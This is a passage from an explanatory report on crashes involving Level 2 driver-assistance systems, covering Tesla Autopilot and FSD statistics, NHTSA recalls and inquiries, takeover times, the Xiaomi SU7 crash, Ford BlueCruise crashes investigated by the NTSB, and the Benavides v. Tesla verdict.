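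These studies make NHTSA's interpretation more plausible, but they don't fully explain its worst cases. A driver who glanced away for two or three seconds could miss a hazard visible for five, but not one visible for more than ten. In the 19 crashes where the hazard was visible that long, the driver must have had a much longer lapse, been asleep, or seen the hazard and waited for the car to respond.

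### Whether supervised cars still crash less

Neither the crash reports nor the glance studies count the crashes that Autopilot prevented. A system that keeps its lane without fatigue could save more lives than are lost when drivers fail to supervise it. For example, if unaided drivers would have ten crashes over some distance, and automation prevents seven of these but causes two new ones because nobody is watching, the total falls from ten to five. The two new crashes would still be avoidable, and NHTSA could still find a defect.

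Tesla says that its cars do crash less. For the third quarter of 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025), the company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 993,000 miles without it. The ratio is more than six to one, but it needs correcting for Autopilot's heavy use on highways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, notes that in 2021 interstate highways carried 26 percent of American mileage and had 10 percent of the crashes. A mile on an interstate therefore had about a third of the crash risk of a mile elsewhere:

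(10/26) ÷ (90/74) ≈ 0.32

Drivers with no automation who kept to interstates would look three times safer than everyone else. That figure covers crashes of all kinds, whereas Tesla counts mainly severe ones, so the correction for Autopilot could be larger or smaller. Cicchino also cites a 2024 analysis by Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's figures for freeway driving and found that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than the company had reported.

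Tesla's newer figures are for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also drives on city streets but is still Level 2. NHTSA had set aside the test version of FSD in the 956 reports. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reported that by February 2026, North American drivers had had 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD on, or one per 5.3 million miles. *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), from the Tesla enthusiast site Teslarati, gives Tesla's estimate of the American average as one per 699,000 miles. It gives a rate of one per 2.1 million miles for Teslas driven manually with emergency braking and similar features active.

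The American average is a poor baseline for Tesla's crash rate. According to Carrier Management (2026), Reuters examined Tesla's method in May 2026 and found that the company had compared its own airbag-deployment crashes with a federal rate that included much milder ones. Ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers Reuters interviewed called the result misleading marketing. heise online's *Tesla FSD* reports that counting only airbag crashes on both sides cut Tesla's claimed advantage from ten to one to about three to one. It adds that the average Tesla was 4.1 years old and the average American car 12.8. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that Tesla's third comparison group, its cars without active safety features, consists of models made before 2014.

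Manually driven Teslas are a much better comparison, and Tesla calls it the most direct one. It shrinks the advantage to about two and a half to one, which is still large. At the manual rate, 4.4 billion miles would have produced about 2,100 major collisions instead of 830, a gap far too big to be chance. Highways don't explain all of the difference, since EVWire, relaying Tesla's data for 2025, gives reductions of 44.7 percent on highways and 40.3 percent on local streets.

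The remaining doubts are about who is driving, when, and which crashes Tesla counts. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and may drive themselves in heavy rain or through a junction they distrust. If they take over because the car is struggling and then crash, Tesla may count the crash as manual driving. According to heise online, Tesla counts a crash against the system only if it was on within the previous five seconds. If NHTSA had used that rule for its override crashes, it could have excluded up to 12 of the 55.

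NHTSA had also criticized the data behind such rates. A Tesla can send crash data to the company only if it has a mobile signal and its antenna survives. Tesla receives data mainly for crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18 percent of the crashes that American police record involve an airbag. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot on that Tesla had not learned about from its cars. Missing crashes wouldn't distort the comparison if they were equally likely to be missing with Autopilot on and off, but nobody outside Tesla can verify that.

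Raw crash counts don't help either, because Tesla publishes no mileage that outsiders can audit. Electrek (2026) reported in July that the number of crashes had reached 826, up 73 percent in a year, and acknowledged that more miles would bring more crashes even if each mile had become safer. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Markey (2026) sent NHTSA a letter complaining of gaps in the agency's data collection.

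Insurers' researchers compare cars that have partial automation with similar cars that don't, which avoids the problem of when drivers switch it on. IIHS (2024) summarizes two such studies of BMWs and Nissans, the first of which used insurance claims. In that study, Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding partial automation brought no further reduction for either the Rogues or the BMWs.

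Cicchino then looked at police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states. Rogues with partial automation had 62 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. Those with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control but no lane centering had 54 percent fewer. Something other than partial automation, about the cars or their owners, was probably responsible for the advantage of the Rogues that had it, because that advantage was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would hardly use the system. Headlights were one possible explanation, because Rogues with the system were more likely to have good ones and the gap was widest in the dark. For BMWs, she found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes, the only kind she could compare fairly.

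Nobody has shown a safety benefit from partial automation in the cars IIHS studied, but that doesn't establish IIHS's conclusion that it is a convenience feature, like heated seats. The cars date from 2013 to 2019, none is a Tesla, and the researchers didn't know whether the system was on in any given crash. If owners used it for a tenth of their miles and it halved the crash rate on those miles, their total crashes would fall by only about 5 percent, which a study of this kind could easily miss.

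## Short-notice handovers and newer driver assistance, 2023–2026

Tesla's December 2023 recall, numbered 23V838, changed Autopilot's warnings and monitoring to try to get drivers to supervise it better. According to Digital Trends, Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis of the crashes but carried out the recall voluntarily. The fix was an over-the-air software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, nearly 99 percent, had the update by late January 2026.

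### What the recall changed

A letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists five problems and the change Tesla made for each.

| Problem | Change to Autopilot |
|---|---|
| Mode confusion after a steering override | An optional setting turns Autopilot on with one pull of the control instead of two. With it on, a steering override cancels the cruise control too |
| Use off highways | Stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic lights and similar controls |
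| Drivers looking away as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers looking away later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced switch-offs, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Alerts that are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the center screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

The first change suits the override crashes well. When steering and speed control stop together, the car slows noticeably, and the driver feels the change without having to read a screen. But Tesla left the setting off in cars already on the road, so owners had to turn it on in a menu. NHTSA's testers found that they could switch it off again while driving.

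Some evidence also supports the suspension, since lockouts became rarer over a month among the Model 3 drivers whom Mueller and colleagues filmed.

NHTSA opened its query into the recall, RQ24009, in April 2024. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the agency's reasons, and the letter adds detail. NHTSA had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, in the same three groups as before: nine frontal crashes, six with loss of traction and five after a steering override. Its test center had also covered the cabin camera, compared the updated software with the old version, and could find no difference in when the warnings began. Tesla had meanwhile changed the sensitivity of the new checks that run after the system is switched on. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had released other updates, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads, without making them part of the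 recall.

The 20 crashes are weak evidence by themselves, because even a very good fix would leave some crashes and nobody outside Tesla knew how far the updated cars had driven. NHTSA therefore asked for weekly mileage with and without the update, and for the number of cars with the single-pull setting on. The camera test is more worrying because it doesn't depend on mileage. Digital Trends reported that, according to Tesla's manual, camera monitoring does not work when something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. If the 2024 test results still hold, drivers in those conditions get their first warning no earlier than they did before the recall.

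Digital Trends' timeline of the Tesla investigations runs to October 2026, two and a half years after the query opened, and lists no result for it.

### How long drivers need

The recall dealt mainly with reminders for the driver to pay attention. A takeover request, which signals a handover, is useful only if it comes early enough.

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how long people take to respond when they have to take over from automated driving. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. People took longer when they were holding a device such as a phone, when the request to take over was only visual, and when they had not yet been through a takeover in the same experiment. They responded faster in more urgent situations.

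People given plenty of time to take over tend to use it, which makes the longest takeover times hard to interpret. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017) with no emergency, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Those figures are useful for designing a relaxed handover but less useful for estimating how fast drivers could react to a barrier.

The 2.7-second average can replace the 1.5 seconds that the stopping-time formula assumed for an attentive driver:

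t = 2.7 + 31.3/14 ≈ 4.9 seconds

At 70 mph on a dry road, a car has to alert an average driver to take over about five seconds, or 155 metres, before it reaches a stationary obstacle. A driver who reacts more slowly needs more warning. The estimate also assumes that the driver brakes hard as soon as he responds, but the studies often count the first touch of the wheel or pedal as the response. A driver can grab the wheel before understanding why he has to take over. Pilots who met an unexpected stall took about twice as long to respond as those who expected it.

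Looking away from the road beforehand also slows a driver's response. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), a report on two Ford crashes, cites a simulator study of manual driving by Horrey and Wickens. In the study, a hazard appeared only after drivers had looked back at the road, when they were about 2.5 seconds from impact. They took two seconds on average to respond after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds after glances of under 1.1 seconds. They crashed more often after the longer glances and never after the shorter ones.

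### The Xiaomi crash in China, March 2025

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, killing the three young women in it. The car had been running Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 system that also changes lanes to follow a route. Three days later, Xiaomi published a timeline based on the car's data.

| Time | What the data showed, according to Xiaomi |
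|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver assistance on, 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Alert for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead, and the car starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers left and brakes |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the barrier. Last confirmed speed about 97 km/h |

The driver had between two and four seconds after the warning. An attentive driver needs about 3.8 seconds to stop from 116 km/h (72 mph), so she could have stopped only if she had close to four seconds. With two seconds, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have braked for half a second and slowed the car by about 13 km/h. According to Xiaomi's data, she took over within about a second, well below the average in the pooled studies, but the handover still came too late.

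That doesn't clear the driver entirely, since anyone using a Level 2 system must watch for roadworks without waiting for a warning. We don't know how early she could have seen the barrier, and so how much time she had in total to respond. The evidence is also limited because the timeline comes from the manufacturer, which had an interest in showing that its car gave a warning and that a human was in control at impact.

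In April 2025 China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance as autonomous driving and to stop using customers to test unfinished software. In September it published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems. Digital Trends reports that on 30 July 2026 China published its first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It sets requirements for responding to hazards and interacting with the driver, and calls for tests by outside organizations, but it covers only Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when prompted, and at Level 4 the car must operate without a driver within its operating limits. The Xiaomi car that crashed in Anhui had a Level 2 system, so GB 44721-2026 would not have applied to it.

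### When the cameras cannot see: EA26002

Xiaomi's software did recognize an obstacle, though late. A machine that doesn't recognize its own failure can't announce a handover at all.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras. It includes what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software meant to recognize when glare, dust or something else in the air has reduced what the cameras can see, and to warn the driver. NHTSA began examining FSD in reduced visibility in October 2024, in an inquiry covering 2.4 million cars. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3.2 million. The Autopilot inquiry went through the same stage before the 2023 recall.

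Reuters, as cited by Digital Trends, linked the upgrade to nine crashes, including a fatal one. NHTSA was concerned that both the original and updated software might miss poor visibility or give drivers too little warning. It has not announced a finding that the system is defective.

How early a warning needs to come depends on why the cameras are performing poorly. Low sun can blind a camera while the driver still sees the road reasonably well, as may have happened at Mountain View. A few seconds' warning could then be enough, because the driver knows what to do as soon as he looks at the road.

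Fog reduces the driver's view as well. By the formula, a car at 70 mph needs 117 metres of clear road to stop on a dry surface. If fog cuts the view to 80 metres, no driver can stop within that distance from 70 mph, however promptly the car hands over. The car can be going no faster than about 55 mph on a dry road, or 45 mph on a wet one. So in fog the software has to slow the car early, or warn the driver before the cameras lose the road, while the view is still long enough for the driver to slow down.

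Digital Trends also describes a driver who said that FSD had failed to slow for a railway crossing in fog while a train was passing, and that he swerved at the last moment. Nobody has published logs to confirm his account. If it is right, he caught the fault without help.

### Ford BlueCruise: a camera on the driver's eyes

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. The camera addresses the NTSB's main criticism of Tesla's torque check, and Ford also blocked hands-free driving on unsuitable roads, as the NTSB had asked Tesla to do. In early 2024, two BlueCruise crashes, each involving a 2022 Mustang Mach-E, killed the drivers of three stopped cars.

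| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 24 February 2024, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March 2024, 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed and limit | 74.7 mph in a 70 zone | 72.4 mph in a 45 zone |
| Hazard | Honda stopped in the center lane | Two cars stopped in the left lane |
| Hazard in view for | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, or less if traffic hid it |
| Alerts to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
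| Gaze in the last 5 seconds, by the camera | 1 second on the road, 4 on the center screen | On the road throughout |
| Collision warning | No record | Requested in the last 0.2 seconds |
| Braking or steering before impact | None | None |

Ford had designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for a vehicle its sensors had never detected moving, because it might otherwise brake for signs and overpasses. The owner's manual did not mention this limitation. The emergency braking could in principle react to stopped vehicles at any speed, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect this generation of systems to detect them with enough confidence to brake in such conditions. In practice, the driver was the only protection against a car stopped in the lane at night.

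#### San Antonio

The San Antonio driver was following directions on the center screen to a charging station. BlueCruise gives its first alert after the driver has looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. If the driver ignores it, the alerts grow more urgent and the car eventually slows to about 6 mph or stops. But any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset the five-second timer. In the last five seconds before the crash, this driver looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, so the monitoring software classed him as attentive.

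The alert sounded eight seconds before impact, when the Honda had been in view for about four seconds. At that speed, a driver has to notice a stationary car at least 3.9 seconds ahead to stop in time, so he still had about four seconds to spot it. But the alert was only a prompt to look up. It gave no information about the Honda, which his car had not reported as a hazard, and a driver who has heard the chime several times on an empty road has little reason to think this one is different.

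Brief looks at the road were unlikely to be enough. The NTSB cites laboratory experiments in which people could spot an obvious hazard in less than half a second of road video when half the scenes contained one. When only one scene in a hundred did, they missed 57 percent of the hazards. A highway at night with sparse traffic is closer to the second case. The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

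He could have avoided the crash by watching the road. Another driver ahead of him had seen the Honda and moved over. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was his distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation, and listed the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. The agency could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit.

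#### Philadelphia

In Philadelphia, the camera system classed the driver as watching the road for all of the last five seconds before impact. A photograph the camera took two seconds before impact shows her left hand holding a dark rectangular object, apparently a phone, at about the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another driver sit in the same position in the same model of car and look at a phone held there, and the software classed his gaze as directed at the windshield every time. The system measured roughly where a driver's eyes pointed, but could not detect whether they were focused on the road or on something nearer.

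She had also been drinking, so this crash is weaker evidence than San Antonio of how ordinary supervisors behave. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, above the legal limit of 0.08. Ford had not designed its monitoring to detect impairment or drowsiness. Newsday reported in March 2026 that prosecutors had charged her with DUI homicide and that the case had no trial date.

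The Mach-E driver's speed left her little time to react. At 71 mph, the stopped cars were in view for about five seconds at most, and an attentive driver would have had to notice them 3.8 seconds ahead to avoid them, which left 1.2 seconds to notice them. At the 45 mph limit, they would have been in view for 7.9 seconds and the driver would have needed 2.9, leaving five. Another car swerved around the stopped cars just ahead of her and may have hidden them for part of that time. The Mach-E's sensors first detected a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact.

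Ford offered an optional feature that limits cruise speed to the posted limit plus a margin of up to 20 mph, but BlueCruise worked without it. The car did not record whether the feature was on. The NTSB inferred that it was off, since 71 mph is more than 20 mph above the temporary limit of 45. This assumes the camera had read the temporary signs. The car's map still gave the limit as 55, which would have allowed 71 mph even with the feature on. Either way, the design let a hands-free car drive through a work zone at more than 70 mph.

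#### What the Safety Board asked for

The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitoring add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and warn sooner. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, already rewards much of this. To earn its top ratings, a car must warn drivers after they look away for three seconds, and after they look away for a total of ten seconds within thirty. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a system that followed this rule would probably have kept warning him as he looked back at the screen.

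Ford noted that one of the drivers was impaired and said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", Shepardson reported for Reuters. In a statement quoted by KTVZ, Ford pointed out that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That is consistent with the NTSB's criticism, which concerned the design. NHTSA had three open BlueCruise investigations of its own when the NTSB presented its findings in March 2026.

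Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. The cars had sent Ford some data from both trips but had not reported the crashes. As with Tesla's crashes, the federal count therefore probably misses some of Ford's.

### What the newest crash reports establish

American carmakers must report a serious crash if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. In these reports, "verified engaged" means that the system was on at some point in that period, not necessarily at impact. A car at 70 mph covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds, and the driver could have taken over or accidentally switched the system off in that time.

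TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* blurs this difference. In October 2025, two Teslas stopped on busy freeways, one in Florida and one in Arizona, and other vehicles hit them, with a death in each crash. TechRadar says Tesla's technology "was active" in both, but the reports it relies on support only the weaker statement. Tesla had blacked out its account of what happened and the software version. TechRadar notes that the drivers may have fallen ill or asleep, and that the system may have stopped the cars for that reason. If so, the safeguard for an unresponsive driver left a stationary car in a live lane, the same hazard the two Ford drivers hit.

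Two crashes from 2026 also need their facts separated from their claims.

| | Katy, Texas, 19 June 2026 | Fairfield, California, 13 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A Tesla Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden FSD | A Tesla drove through a closed section of Interstate 80 and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers |
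| Claimed | The driver told the sheriff's office that driver assistance was engaged. Tesla said he had pressed the accelerator all the way down and reached 73 mph | The driver, 22, reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD on |
| Not established in public | Why he pressed the pedal | Whether FSD was on at impact, and whether the car had warned him |

The claims about the Katy crash come from The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026), and the investigators' finding comes from Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, because a driver can switch the system on, override part of it with the accelerator and still believe that it is driving. The data would fit either a man who meant to speed up or one who mistook the accelerator for the brake.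 The finding makes a software fault an unlikely explanation for the speed, but it does not establish whether he was confused about who was in control.

The Fairfield crash described by Digital Trends resembles the emergency-scene crashes that led NHTSA to open its Autopilot inquiry in 2021. Cones, flares and emergency lights marked the closure, and a police dashcam filmed the Tesla entering it. The only evidence that FSD was in control is the driver's reported statement. The car's logs could settle whether the system was on, but the California Highway Patrol has not released the car's model or software version.

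If he was asleep, the takeover times from the experiments don't apply to him, because the experiments tested only people who were awake. The car would have had to detect that he was asleep and then wake him or stop safely. Whether the cabin camera could see his eyes at midnight is unknown, though Tesla's manual lists poor light among the conditions that stop it from working.

### The Benavides verdict

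Most lawsuits over Autopilot crashes have ended without a jury dividing the fault, but a jury did so in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal case in Florida. In April 2019 a man driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control but left Autopilot's steering on.

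The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let Autopilot run on roads it was not designed for. The NTSB found the same fault when it investigated the Delray Beach crash, which had happened a month earlier. Tesla blamed the driver, who said he had been reaching for his phone. In August 2025 the jury held the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent.

Tesla's bill was much larger than a third. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed its share, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone:

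0.33 × 129 + 200 ≈ $243 million

Tesla said it would appeal. Digital Trends reported that the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, leaving a federal appeals court as the next step.

In the Tempe and Air France cases, one side ended up with all of the criminal blame. A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentages, and this one assigned the larger share to the driver, who had been looking for his phone. The percentages are a judgment about fault and can't be calculated from the car's logs. The jurors had heard that the driver's foot was on the accelerator and still held Tesla partly responsible, so the confirmed override at Katy may not be enough to clear Tesla of all responsibility for that crash in a civil court.
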